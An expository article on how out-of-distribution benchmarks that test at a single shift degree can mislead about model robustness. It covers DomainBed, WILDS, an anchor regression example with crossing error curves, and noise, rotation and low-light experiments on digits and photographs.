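# Why out-of-distribution benchmarks with fixed shift degrees can mislead about model robustness

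## What a shift degree is and how benchmarks come to fix it

Out-of-distribution benchmarks measure how well a machine-learning model works on data unlike its training data. Developers usually test a new model first on held-back examples from the same source as the training data. These examples are in-distribution, meaning they follow the same probability distribution as the training data. In use, the model will process data from other hospitals and cameras, and data collected in other weather. Researchers call the difference between the training data and this later data a distribution shift, and they call data from the changed distribution out-of-distribution, or OOD. Accuracy often drops considerably under such a shift, and researchers use OOD benchmarks to measure the drop and compare models and training methods.

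Many of these benchmarks cover many kinds of shift but include each at a single strength, or average over a few strengths. A model can do well under a mild shift and fail under a stronger shift of the same kind, so the choice of strength affects how well a benchmark score measures robustness.

### Kind and degree

A driver-assistance system may learn to find lane markings in camera images of summer roads, for example, and then have to work in January snow. *SnowyLane* (Gamerdinger, Wetzel and colleagues, 2025) uses a driving simulator to render German rural roads with three amounts of snow. At the lowest level, the verges are white but the markings remain visible on a wet road. At the middle level, cars have left tyre tracks, and snow partly hides the markings at the road's edge. At the highest level, snow hides both the markings and the asphalt. Snow cover is the kind of shift (fog or darkness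 would be other kinds), and the amount of snow is the shift degree.

A scale of shift degrees only needs to put shifts in order. Canadian road authorities, for instance, sort winter roads into five classes, from at least three metres of clear pavement down to no clear wheel path. *Winter Road Surface Condition Recognition Using A Pretrained Deep Convolutional Network* (2018) uses these classes for its images. Nobody has to decide whether losing the second wheel path is a bigger step than losing the first. *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2023) defines degree in a similar way. It takes one kind of shift at a time and numbers the test domains, which are test sets each drawn from one distribution, from 0 for the clean data up to the strongest shift.

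An ordinal scale doesn't reliably show how steeply performance declines, because the apparent slope depends on how closely someone happened to space the levels. Renumbering the levels without changing their order can change that slope, but it doesn't affect which level is worst or whether two models swap ranks between levels.

### How benchmarks fix the degree

In most OOD benchmarks, the test domains differ in kind and don't form a scale. PACS, an image benchmark introduced by Li, Yang and colleagues (2017) in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*, has four domains: photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. A model is trained on three and tested on the fourth. Its designers considered the size of the shift and wanted a harder test than VLCS, an older benchmark made only of photo collections. Moving to an unseen domain reduced accuracy by 20.2% on average in PACS, against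 10.0% in VLCS. The designers also described a "wide spectrum of visual abstraction" from photo to sketch, but the protocol doesn't use that spectrum. Each test has a different training set, so the tests share no starting point for measuring degrees of shift, and a model tested on sketches is never tested on images partway between photo and sketch.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a testbed that applies the same hide-one-domain protocol to seven datasets, including PACS and VLCS, and averages the scores over the hidden domains. Two of the seven have ordered domains. One of them, Rotated MNIST, consists of handwritten digits rotated by 0° to 75° in steps of 15°. The training data always include an angle only 15° from the hidden one, so the gap between training and test never grows. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary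 method of training a model to minimise its average error on the training data, scored about 99% at the four inner angles and 95.6% and 96.7% at the two ends, where the model had to extrapolate.

The other ordered dataset, Colored MNIST, has three domains, in which a digit's colour agrees with the correct label at a rate of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.9. ERM scored 72.7%, 73.2% and 10.0% when each in turn was the hidden domain. It scored only 10.0% on the last because a model trained at 0.1 and 0.2 learns that colour usually disagrees with the label, while at 0.9 it usually agrees. The main results table averages the three scores into a single entry, 52.0%, which is close to chance on a two-class problem and more than 20 points away from the score on any of the domains.

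Averaging can also hide differences between methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that no algorithm beat ERM by more than one point on average. In one of their three comparisons, they tuned each method on data from the test domain. There, invariant risk minimisation (a method that looks for features with the same relation to the label in every training domain) reached 65.2% on the hardest Colored MNIST domain, while ERM reached 30.0%. Averaged over all seven datasets, the two methods were 0.3 points apart. Tuning on the test domain is not a fair benchmark, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz stress, but averaging would shrink a gap on a single domain in the same way under any tuning rule.

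*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice rather than constructed ones, across domains such as hospitals, wildlife cameras and writers of product reviews. On the tumour-detection dataset, ERM scored 93.2% on slides from the hospitals it had trained on and 70.3% on slides from a new one. Hospitals have no natural order, and the benchmark has no scale for how much they differ. One could perhaps be built from the staining of the slides, which earlier work suggests is the main difference between hospitals.

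WILDS included a dataset only if its shift caused a large drop in performance, and it left out several real shifts that did not. This rule makes sense for a benchmark meant to spur better methods, but it means that the drops in WILDS can't be used to estimate how much a typical shift hurts performance.

ImageNet-C, by contrast, has a proper severity scale. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as snow and fog, to photos at five severity levels each, though the usual score combines all five. Other benchmarks use the same images at one level. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that edit a model's internal representations, uses two kinds of noise at severity 4, where accuracy drops consistently, and omits severity 5 because the object is often no longer recognisable.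 The size of the accuracy drop again helped determine the shift degree.

*Rethinking GA²Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski et al., 2026) still cites DomainBed and WILDS as the reference points for OOD evaluation. It also repeats the common division of shifts into diversity shift, where test inputs come from a region the training data did not cover, and correlation shift, where a misleading association in the training data weakens or reverses at test time. Either kind of shift can be slight or severe, so this division does not specify degree.

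### What one score leaves open

Let A_f(d) be the accuracy of model f on the test domain with shift degree d. The model's performance curve is the plot of A_f(d) against d. A benchmark that fixes the degree at d₀ reports one point on this curve, A_f(d₀).

Users care about other quantities. One is performance in use. Koh and colleagues write a test distribution as a weighted mixture of domains, and the same device works for degrees. If a share w(d) of the cases met in use has degree d, and the shares sum to 1, then accuracy in use is

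U_f = Σ w(d) · A_f(d)

(This is exact for accuracy, which is an average over examples. It fails for measures such as the F1 score, which do not average in this way.) Subtracting it from the benchmark score gives the error of taking one for the other:

A_f(d₀) − U_f = Σ w(d) · [A_f(d₀) − A_f(d)]

Suppose the curve falls as d grows. If every case in use has a shift degree above the benchmark's d₀, each bracket is positive and the benchmark overestimates performance in use. If every case has a degree below d₀, each bracket is negative and the benchmark underestimates it. If cases fall on both sides of d₀, the errors partly cancel, and the sign of the total error depends on the weights and the shape of the curve.

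Worst-case performance is the minimum of A_f(d) over a stated range of degrees. If d₀ lies in that range, the score at d₀ can overestimate worst-case performance but cannot underestimate it.

A crossover between models f and g is a shift degree at which A_f(d) − A_g(d) changes sign, so that the better model becomes the worse one. A test at d₀ shows which model is better only at d₀. Adding a clean test set reveals a crossover somewhere in between if the models' ranking on it differs from their ranking at d₀. If the rankings agree, the curves may still cross twice in between, or may cross just beyond d₀.

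Gamerdinger and colleagues tested several existing lane detectors, including SCNN and UFLD, and counted a lane point as correct if it fell within five pixels of the true position. On summer roads, SCNN scored 0.92 and UFLD 0.82. On fully snow-covered roads, the baseline versions, apparently those trained only on summer scenes, scored 0.04 and 0.62. A buyer who saw only the summer results would choose SCNN. But if a share p of the driving is on fully snow-covered roads and the rest is on summer roads, SCNN scores higher overall only when 0.10 · (1 − p) is greater than 0.58 · p, or when p is below about 15%.

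The results for light snow, 0.56 for SCNN and 0.63 for UFLD, would put the crossover before the markings disappear, but they deserve caution because the same table lists 0.04 for SCNN on all three snow levels pooled. Light snow makes up a third of the pooled images, so a score of 0.56 there would bring the average to at least about 0.19. Either one of the figures is wrong or the rows come from different models. In both cases, the crossover still occurs between summer and full snow cover.

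The rules about over- and underestimation depend on the curve falling, which it doesn't always do. According to the *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset* (2020), a collection of real winter drives, existing perception methods all get worse as snowfall gets heavier. But Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, sorted those drives and a second set from Michigan by the number of snowflakes in the laser scans, and found that five car detectors got better as the snow got heavier. Filtering the snowflakes out of the Michigan scans raised precision by 6.72% on average and left the upward trend in place, so the snowflakes themselves were not helping. Cars that return more laser points are easier to detect, and the cars in the heavy-snow scans returned more of them, perhaps because settled snow made the cars larger and less mirror-like.

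A scale can rank test sets correctly by snowfall even though something else changes along with the snow. If performance rises with the shift degree, a harsh test makes the model look more robust than it is, and a mild test makes it look less robust. Synthetic corruptions largely avoid the problem because the underlying photo stays the same at every level, but field data seldom do.

### In what sense the conclusion is biased

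Li and colleagues write that a largely fixed degree may lead to biased conclusions. The measured accuracy itself is an unbiased estimate of A_f(d₀) if the test images are a fair sample at degree d₀, and a larger sample makes it more precise. The conclusion is biased when someone reads that accuracy as an estimate of U_f, or of the accuracy at some other degree. Collecting more images at d₀ does not reduce this bias.

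Their central argument concerns the usual pair of scores, one on clean data and one on a single shifted test set. At least two different patterns of generalisation, which they label A and B, can pass through the same two points. Invented accuracies show how far apart such patterns can be:

| Shift degree | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern A (%) | 95 | 90 | 85 | 80 | 75 | 70 | 65 | 60 |
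| Pattern B (%) | 95 | 95 | 94 | 92 | 85 | 70 | 45 | 20 |

Models A and B tie on a benchmark with test sets at degrees 0 and 5. B is clearly the better model for someone whose data stay between degrees 1 and 4, but it is 40 points worse than A at degree 7. The models tie at degree 5 because that is where their order reverses. If the designers had chosen degree 4 instead, B would have won by ten points, and readers might well have considered it the more robust model in general, despite its much lower worst-case performance.

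This argument holds only if the accuracy curve could take many shapes. If every model lost accuracy along the same kind of line, differing only in where it started and how fast it fell, a clean score and one shifted score would be enough to work out the rest. The argument alone can't rule that out or establish how often patterns like A and B occur together. Those questions need experimental evidence, and Li and colleagues report observing both patterns together in their experiments on digits and photographs.

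Researchers in this field already accept that robustness to one kind of shift need not carry over to another. Koh and colleagues gave this as a reason for building WILDS, citing models that withstand corrupted images but not a change of dataset. Anyone who accepts this would need a further reason to assume that robustness carries over from one degree of shift to another.

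## A linear regression in which the best predictor changes with the size of the shift

Performance curves can cross even in a linear regression with one input, which is simple enough to calculate every model's error at every shift degree by hand. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2019) uses such an example to motivate a training method that guards against shifts of a limited size.

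### The model and its error

The task is to predict a number Y from a number X. A third variable, H, influences both but appears nowhere in the data. Statisticians call such a variable a hidden confounder. The equations are

H = ε_H

X = t + H + ε_X

Y = X + 2H + ε_Y

The three noise terms ε are independent and standard normal. An outside intervention shifts X by an amount t, without changing H or how Y depends on X and H.

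In the training data, a variable A takes the place of t. It equals +1 or −1 with equal probability and might record which of two experimental batches a measurement came from. The person fitting the model knows A, but the finished predictor uses only X.

A predictor multiplies X by some coefficient b. Substituting the equations into its error gives

Y − bX = (1−b)t + (3−b)ε_H + (1−b)ε_X + ε_Y

The noise terms are independent with mean zero, so squaring and averaging leaves only the squares:

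MSE(b, t) = (1−b)²(t² + 1) + (3−b)² + 1

The error depends on t only through t², so |t| can serve as the shift degree. |t| measures distance from the centre of the training data, which are an even mix of t = 1 and t = −1. Held-out training data therefore give the same error as a test set at t = 1, and a test set at t = 0.5 is less spread out than the training data.

Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives the best coefficient at each shift, b = 1 + 2/(t² + 2). It falls from 2 at t = 0 towards 1 as t grows, so no coefficient is best at two different degrees of shift.

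### Four predictors

Rothenhäusler and colleagues compare four ways of choosing b from the training data.

Partialling out A means removing from X and Y whatever A explains, then regressing what is left of Y on what is left of X. The remainder of X is H + ε_X, which has variance 2, and the remainder of Y is 3H + ε_X + ε_Y. Their covariance is 4, so b = 4/2 = 2.

Ordinary least squares, which is ERM for a linear model with squared error, does not use A. The covariance of X and Y is 5 and the variance of X is 3, so b = 5/3.

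The causal coefficient, b = 1, is the number in front of X in the equation for Y. If someone raises X by one unit and leaves H alone, Y rises by b. H is hidden, but instrumental-variables regression can still recover b because A affects Y only through X. It divides the covariance of A and Y by the covariance of A and X, both of which are 1.

Anchor regression takes its name from A, the anchor variable. It splits the residual Y − bX into a part that A can predict linearly and a remainder, then minimises the mean square of the remainder plus γ times the mean square of the predictable part. The user chooses γ. Here the predictable part is (1−b)A, so the quantity to minimise is

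(1−b)²(γ + 1) + (3−b)² + 1

The minimum lies at b = 1 + 2/(γ + 2), which is 9/7 for γ = 5. The four methods are the same method with different values of γ. Setting γ to 0 gives partialling out, and setting it to 1 gives least squares. As γ grows without limit, b approaches the causal coefficient.

Putting the four coefficients into the error formula gives these mean squared errors:

| Shift t | Partialling out (b = 2) | Least squares (b = 5/3) | Anchor regression, γ = 5 (b = 9/7) | Causal coefficient (b = 1) | Lowest error |
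|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.25 | 3.33 | 4.04 | 5.00 | Partialling out |
| 1 | 4.00 | 3.67 | 4.10 | 5.00 | Least squares |
| 2.5 | 9.25 | 6.00 | 4.53 | 5.00 | Anchor regression |
| 4 | 19.00 | 10.33 | 5.33 | 5.00 | Causal coefficient |
| Any t | t² + 3 | 0.44t² + 3.22 | 0.08t² + 4.02 | 5 | Depends on t |

### Where the lead changes and why

The crossovers are easier to find with u = b − 1, the amount by which a coefficient exceeds the causal one. The error becomes

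MSE = 5 − (4u − 2u²) + u²t²

Two predictors with excesses u₁ and u₂ have equal error when t² = 4/(u₁ + u₂) − 2. As t increases, the predictor with the lowest error of the four changes from partialling out to least squares at t² = 0.4 (t ≈ 0.63), then to anchor regression at t² = 2.2 (t ≈ 1.48), and then to the causal coefficient at t² = 12 (t ≈ 3.46).

The same formula shows why the best predictor changes with the size of the shift. The causal coefficient doesn't use X to estimate H, so it always misses the 2H in Y (variance 4) and the noise ε_Y (variance 1), giving an error of 5 at every shift. The other predictors use the fact that H raises X and Y together. When nothing else has moved X, a high X suggests a high H, so predicting a larger Y than the causal effect alone would justify improves accuracy. This lowers the error by 4u − 2u², whatever the shift. But when an outside force adds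 t to X, the prediction rises as if H were higher. H hasn't changed, so the prediction is off by an extra ut on average, which adds u²t² to the mean squared error. Partialling out lowers the error by 2 but adds t², while anchor regression lowers it by only 0.98 but adds only 0.08t².

The same pattern occurs in intensive care. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) point out in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* that clinicians give vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, to severely ill patients, so vasopressor use is associated with higher mortality. A model can use the drugs as a sign of severity. At a hospital that prescribes them more liberally, the same dose indicates a less severe illness, and the model's error grows with the difference in prescribing policy.

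### What a benchmark fixed at one shift would conclude

The ranking of the methods depends on which row of the table a benchmark uses. At t = 0.5, partialling out appears the most robust and the causal coefficient the least, with an error more than 50% higher. At t = 4, the ranking is exactly reversed, and partialling out has nearly four times the error of the causal coefficient.

The designer at t = 1 would conclude that special robustness methods bring no benefit, since least squares beats all three alternatives. Least squares wins at any test shift between 0.63 and 1.48, roughly the size of the differences already present in the training data. The example shows that a strong result for ERM, like the one in DomainBed, is compatible with large differences between methods at stronger shifts, though it doesn't show that those differences exist in DomainBed.

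Averaging over several shifts doesn't solve the problem. Each method's error is a constant plus a multiple of t², so its average over a set of shifts equals its error at a single shift, the root mean square of the set. Averaging the four numerical rows of the table is therefore the same as testing at t ≈ 2.42, where anchor regression has the lowest error, 4.50, against 5.00 for the causal coefficient, 5.83 for least squares and 8.88 for partialling out. The shift of 4 contributes 16 of the 23.5 in the sum of squares, so the result depends largely on whether that shift is included.

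However, two test sets are in principle enough to predict the errors at larger shifts here, because all four error curves are linear in t². Partialling out has errors of 3.25 at t = 0.5 and 4.00 at t = 1, which imply a slope of 1 in t² and correctly predict an error of 19 at t = 4. This prediction requires numerical values of t, which an ordinal severity scale doesn't provide. Extrapolating also magnifies sampling error. With 5,000 independent test cases at each of the two mild shifts, the predicted 19 would have a standard error of about 2.

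### Worst-case error over a stated range

The main theorem of Rothenhäusler and colleagues concerns worst-case performance. They prove that the quantity anchor regression minimises is equal to the largest mean squared error over all shifts up to a certain strength, and that γ sets this strength. For any coefficient vector b,

E_train[((Id − P_A)(Y − Xᵀb))²] + γ · E_train[(P_A(Y − Xᵀb))²] = sup over v in C^γ of E_v[(Y − Xᵀb)²]

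where C^γ = { v : vvᵀ ⪯ γ · M · E_train[AAᵀ] · Mᵀ }

P_A gives the part of a variable that A can predict linearly, and Id leaves a variable unchanged. The vector v lists the amounts that a shift adds to X, Y and H, and E_v is the average under that shift. The matrix M contains how strongly A acts on each variable in training. The symbol ⪯ means that the right-hand matrix minus the left-hand one has no negative eigenvalues. C^γ contains the shifts in directions in which A moved the training data, with sizes up to √γ times the typical size in training.

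In the one-input example, v is (t, 0, 0) and the condition reduces to t² ≤ γ. The left side of the theorem is (1−b)²(γ + 1) + (3−b)² + 1, which is just the error formula with γ in place of t². Error never falls as |t| grows, so this is also the largest error in the range, and the theorem is proved for this case. (With several shift parameters, finding the worst combination may take a search.)

"Most robust" therefore has a definite meaning only for a stated range of shifts. For shifts with |t| up to T, the coefficient 1 + 2/(T² + 2) has the lowest worst-case error, 5 − 4/(T² + 2). Least squares is the most robust predictor for T = 1, with a worst-case error of 3.67, and anchor regression with γ = 5 is the most robust for T = √5, with a worst-case error of 4.43. Even for T = 4, the best coefficient is 10/9, with a worst-case error of 4.78. The causal coefficient, 1, came first in that row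 of the table only because the table included no coefficient between 1 and 9/7.

The causal coefficient is optimal only when the range of shift sizes has no upper limit, because every other coefficient then has an unbounded error. More generally, Bühlmann (2018) shows in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* that causal parameters minimise the worst-case error over perturbations of any strength, provided that the perturbations don't act directly on Y and don't change how Y depends on X. Real shifts are rarely unlimited, and Kook, Sick and Bühlmann (2021) observe in *Distributional Anchor Regression* that causal models often predict less well than other models when the shifts in the test data are bounded.

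Compared with least squares, anchor regression with γ = 5 has an error 0.44 higher under a mild shift (t = 1) and 1.47 lower under a strong one (t = 2.5). Which method is better overall depends on how often strong shifts occur, so a user needs to know something about future shifts before choosing γ.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues also show how to choose γ using probability. If X, Y and A are jointly normal, anchor regression minimises a quantile of the mean squared error across values of A. Setting γ to about 3.84, for instance, minimises the 95th percentile of this error. A user can then specify a share of cases to protect instead of a maximum shift, though this assumes that future values of A follow the training distribution.

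### Where the result stops applying

The theorem assumes linear equations and noise that doesn't change with the shift. Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, proves that the theorem still holds when noise levels differ between training environments, but its error bound then uses the average noise across them. The error at a single noisy hospital can therefore exceed the bound, even if the hospital's shift lies inside the protected range.

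The assumption of linearity matters more. Londschien, Burger and colleagues have no comparable guarantee for their version of anchor regression built from decision trees. Tree models predict a constant value outside the range of their training data, so their errors need not follow a parabola in t, and two test sets would no longer determine the curve.

The modeller also has to know the direction of the shift, at least in the sense that the training data must contain smaller shifts in the same direction. A noisy measurement of A weakens the protection, as Oberst, Thams and colleagues (2021) show in *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance*. If half of the measurement's variance is noise, anchor regression with γ = 5 protects against shifts up to t² = 3 instead of t² = 5. The modeller can't tell from one noisy measurement how much protection is missing, but two independent ones are enough to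 restore the full guarantee.

A single number for shift strength can be too crude when shifts occur in more than one direction. Londschien constructs a case with two inputs in which 90% of the training data have shifts of size 1 along the first input, and 10% have shifts of size 3 along the second. Ordinary anchor regression measures each direction by its average squared shift, which is 0.9 for both. To cover the rare shift it needs γ = 10, but it then also guards against shifts of size 3 along the first input, where no training shift was larger than 1. This reduces accuracy in the common environments. Londschien instead penalises the average over the worst-affected environments rather than over all of them, which covers the rare shift with γ = 1.

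A second example by Rothenhäusler and colleagues changes which variable the shift acts on. The outside force now moves the hidden variable, so that H = t + ε_H, X = H + ε_X and Y = X + 2H + ε_Y. In training, A again takes the place of t. The error formula is the same as before with the roles of 1 and 3 exchanged:

MSE(b, t) = (3−b)²(t² + 1) + (1−b)² + 1

Refitting the first three methods to the new training data gives coefficients of 2, 7/3 and 19/7. Their errors are identical to those in the table, so the two crossovers are still at 0.63 and 1.48. The causal coefficient is still 1, but its error is now 4t² + 5. It is the worst of the four at every shift, with an error of 6 at t = 0.5 and 69 at t = 4. The predictor with a constant error of 5 is now b = 3, because shifting H by one unit moves X by one and Y by three. So if a benchmark showed the causal coefficient winning at a strong shift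 in X, we could not infer that it would also win under a shift in H, however many degrees of shift in X the benchmark covered.

The intensive-care study tests how far the example's lesson applies to real data. Londschien, Burger and colleagues used records of 400,000 patients from nine databases on three continents. They trained models on databases of mostly adult patients and tested them on databases left out of training. They had marked three databases in advance as especially dissimilar, including one from a children's hospital in China. When the tree-based models predicted creatinine, a measure of kidney function, values of γ above 1 reduced the mean squared error by about 3% at the children's hospital and by about 1% on four other databases. Gains of this size can matter more than they appear to, since for some databases a model trained only on local patients would have needed about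 twice as many patients to match the improved model.

Shift degree is also hard to measure outside a constructed example. In this study, prediction was simply harder in some databases than in others, so the largest errors didn't always mark the largest shifts. The researchers instead counted how many local patients they needed to train a model as good as the imported one. They reasoned that a small number means the outside data were of little use. By this measure, the children's hospital was the furthest from the training data, at fewer than 100 patients. Anchor regression tended to help most in the databases furthest from the training data, as the theory predicts, although the children's hospital gained relatively little when the researchers expressed the gains in patients.

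Choosing γ remained difficult. The usual procedure is to leave out one training database at a time and pick the γ that works best on average across the left-out databases. This typically gave a γ between 1 and 4, which the researchers consider reasonable for hospitals similar to the training hospitals but too small for the three dissimilar databases.

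## Digits and photographs under increasing noise, rotation and darkness

In the regression example, one formula gave every predictor's error at every shift degree. Neural networks have no such formula, so researchers have to build test sets at many degrees and measure performance at each one. Li and colleagues did this for handwritten digits and small photographs.

### The data and the models

Their NoisyMNIST dataset adds Gaussian noise to MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Pixel brightness ranges from 0 to 1, and the researchers clipped any value that the noise pushed outside this range. The standard deviation of the noise rises by 0.08 per degree, from 0 at degree 0 to 0.8 at degree 10. RotatedMNIST turns the digits by 10° per degree, up to 80°. LowLightCIFAR10 uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. It darkens the photos and strengthens their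 shot noise (the grain of a picture taken with too little light), two changes that occur together in dim light.

For the digits, every test domain contains the same 10,000 images with a different amount of noise or rotation. A drop in accuracy between two degrees of shift therefore can't come from harder handwriting. With 10,000 images, the standard error of each model's accuracy is at most half a percentage point.

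The researchers trained networks on degrees 0 and 1 only, with ERM and more than 20 domain generalisation algorithms, which use the differences between training domains to prepare a model for unseen ones. For each algorithm, they trained 20 models with different starting weights and settings. The networks ranged from a four-layer convolutional network with about 0.37 million parameters ("the small network" below) to ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network with about 25 million. The researchers trained every network from scratch and did not add distorted copies of the training images.

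### Slightly stronger noise

One might expect a model that copes with moderate noise to cope with slightly more. To test this, Li and colleagues ranked each algorithm's 20 models by accuracy at degree 4 and followed the best three to degrees 5 and 6. This table gives the average accuracy (%) for some of the algorithms, with the spread across models after the ± sign:

| Network | Algorithm | Degree 4 | Degree 5 | Degree 6 |
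|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | ERM | 77.8 ± 2.8 | 47.7 ± 5.2 | 26.5 ± 5.0 |
| Small network | CAD | 94.1 ± 1.0 | 78.7 ± 3.1 | 58.6 ± 4.0 |
| Small network | Mixup | 93.2 ± 0.4 | 84.1 ± 2.3 | 69.2 ± 1.9 |
| ResNet-50 | ERM | 97.4 ± 0.3 | 84.0 ± 5.5 | 54.8 ± 14.6 |
| ResNet-50 | Spectral Decoupling | 97.8 ± 0.4 | 92.4 ± 2.1 | 76.5 ± 6.0 |
| ResNet-50 | Mixup | 85.4 ± 3.7 | 49.2 ± 16.2 | 26.6 ± 13.2 |
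| ResNet-50 | VREx | 64.6 ± 1.7 | 32.1 ± 2.3 | 17.4 ± 0.9 |

(CAD discourages features that reveal which training domain an image came from. Mixup trains on blends of images from different domains. Spectral Decoupling penalises large outputs, and VREx penalises differences in error between the training domains.)

With ResNet-50, ERM and Spectral Decoupling are nearly tied at degree 4, but Spectral Decoupling is almost 22 points ahead at degree 6. On a benchmark fixed at degree 4, Spectral Decoupling would seem to bring no benefit. With the small network, CAD leads Mixup by 0.9 points at degree 4 but trails it by 5.4 at degree 5 and 10.6 at degree 6. The lead at degree 4 is no larger than the spread among CAD's own models, so it is safer to call the two algorithms tied there. The gap at degree 6 is well outside the spreads.

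VREx on ResNet-50 has the largest relative drop, losing half its accuracy in a single step. Li and colleagues call such a step slight, and it does look small, but it raises the standard deviation of the noise by a quarter, from 0.32 to 0.40.

The algorithms' ranking also depends on the network. Of the nine in the full table, Mixup keeps the most accuracy with the small network, but with ResNet-50 it ends up with less than half of ERM's accuracy. So the table gives little reason to prefer any one algorithm.

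### How the choice of models affects the result

Choosing models by their score at degree 4 could exaggerate the later drop. The best three of 20 may owe part of their lead to quirks that help only at degree 4, and that part would vanish at any other degree. The appendix of the study allows a check, because it also lists small networks chosen by their accuracy on clean digits:

| Shift degree | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
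|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM (%) | 99.4 | 98.7 | 97.3 | 82.7 | 48.4 | 22.0 | 12.9 | 10.8 | 10.1 |
| CAD (%) | 99.3 | 98.8 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 77.7 | 48.1 | 26.4 | 13.5 | 11.6 |
| Mixup (%) | 99.5 | 98.9 | 98.0 | 93.8 | 81.1 | 64.7 | 49.5 | 30.2 | 21.4 |

The drop remains and is larger. ERM models chosen on clean digits lose 55% of their accuracy between degrees 4 and 5, while those chosen at degree 4 lose 39%. CAD and Mixup also lose a larger share. The crossover between CAD and Mixup remains too, but it comes one degree earlier, with CAD slightly ahead at degree 3 and almost 17 points behind at degree 5. The spreads at degree 5 are wide (16 points for CAD), but the difference is clear among models chosen at degree 2, where Mixup reaches 71.6 ± 2.5% and CAD 51.1 ± 4.9%.

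These curves are perhaps the study's best evidence against testing at only one degree of shift. At degree 2, all three algorithms are within about 1.3 points of one another, so a benchmark fixed at that degree would make them look equally robust. But at degree 5, Mixup is 43 points ahead of ERM.

However, choosing models by their scores at degree 4 did help at degree 5. ERM models chosen this way reached 47.7% accuracy at degree 5, more than twice that of models chosen on clean digits. The figures from Li and colleagues therefore support the claim that a score at one degree helps to pick better models for the next, although models with similar scores can still differ widely there. This is weaker than their own conclusion, which is that we may learn very little about robustness at some degrees from robustness at others.

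The gap between ERM and Spectral Decoupling on ResNet-50 is less certain. The appendix also lists models chosen at degree 4, but at degree 6 it gives 55.3 ± 12.4% for ERM and 59.4 ± 22.4% for Spectral Decoupling, a gap of 4 points instead of 22. Both captions mention the top three models, but the appendix figures seem to be averages over five. For instance, CAD's average on clean digits is 63.1%, about what three models at 98% and two at chance level would give.

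If that is right, we can calculate that the two extra Spectral Decoupling models averaged about 95% at degree 4 and 34% at degree 6, while the best three fell from 98% to 77%. The gap grew from less than three points to more than 40. The advantage of Spectral Decoupling over ERM may therefore be mostly luck, but even runs of the same algorithm can be close at degree 4 and far apart at degree 6.

Li and colleagues also searched their whole pool for the best models at each degree and plotted how those models did at the other degrees. The models chosen for each degree are by definition the best at that degree, so the curves have to cross or touch, and only the size of the gaps between them is informative. The best models at degree 4 lost more than 10% at degree 5 and were often much worse than other models under stronger noise. Larger networks narrowed the gaps at the strong end of the scale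 but did not close them. Training on more degrees also narrowed the gaps, but slowly, and it reduced the advantage of the special algorithms over ERM.

### Darker photographs

Accuracy declines more gradually on the darkened photographs than on the noisy digits, where the small network collapses at a single step. After ordinary ERM training, EfficientNet-b0, a network with about 5.3 million parameters, scores 80.9% on clean photos, 70.7% at degree 4, 50.3% at degree 6 and 26.7% at degree 8.

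The ranking of algorithms can also reverse here as the shift increases. Among small networks chosen for their accuracy at degree 10, ERM beats VREx by 35 points on clean photos (73.7% against 38.5%). ERM is still ahead at degree 8, but VREx leads by 2 points at degree 9 and by 5 at degree 10 (27.1 ± 2.3% against 21.7 ± 0.7%). A benchmark that contained only the darkest level would rank VREx first, even though few users would give up 35 points on clean photos to gain 5 at that level.

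Larger networks do not always do better on these photos. Among ERM models chosen by their accuracy at degree 9, the small networks averaged 28.6% at that degree and the ResNet-50 models 18.3%. The ResNet-50 models fell from 77.7% at degree 1 to 18.4% at degree 2, just beyond the training data, while the small networks still scored 75.9% at degree 2. So even with the same photos and training method, one network can break down at a very low degree and another at a much higher one.

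### Features that fail at different degrees

Li and colleagues attribute the sudden drops to the features a model relies on. They compared the ERM and CAD models that scored best at degree 10 of the noisy digits, where ERM was the weakest algorithm and CAD the strongest. (A developer without data at that degree couldn't choose models this way.) They then applied Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most influence a network's prediction.

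Both models classify clean digits very accurately, but the ERM model relies on small local details and the CAD model on the overall shape of the digit. A short piece of a stroke may be enough to tell a clean 7 from a clean 1, and ERM uses any feature that predicts well in training, whether or not it would still do so after a shift. Moderate noise makes such details unreadable. The overall shape remains usable at higher noise levels, probably because it involves many more pixels, whose random errors partly cancel out.

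On this account, a model's accuracy stays high while its features remain readable and falls steeply once they don't. The regression example had a similar trade-off between small and large shifts, but no sudden break. The breaking point depends on the kind of shift and the task, so a benchmark designer can't assume it lies within the range tested.

The evidence for this explanation is thin, consisting of heat maps for a few digits from two models at two degrees of shift. A stronger test would be to train a network without access to local details and check whether its breaking point moves to a higher degree.

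### From strong shifts back to mild ones

Li and colleagues tested whether developers can avoid the problem by concentrating on the strongest shift, on the assumption that a model able to handle it will also handle milder ones. They trained ERM models on clean data together with data from one shifted domain, averaged the results over 20 models in each case, and compared them with models trained on clean data alone.

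Training on a strong shift does not always make models robust to milder ones. Models trained with strong Gaussian noise were generally more robust to weaker noise as well. But training on upright digits and digits turned by a large angle could even reduce accuracy at the smallest rotations, compared with training on upright digits only. Results for low light were mixed. Adding photos of darkness degree 5 to the training data made models robust to milder darkness, but adding photos of degree 10 made them significantly worse at milder darkness and also reduced their accuracy on clean photos.

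In a preliminary experiment, the researchers also tried impulse noise, which sets random pixels to extreme values. Training on its strongest degree gave a pattern like that of low light rather than Gaussian noise, so two kinds of pixel noise can give different patterns on the same digits.

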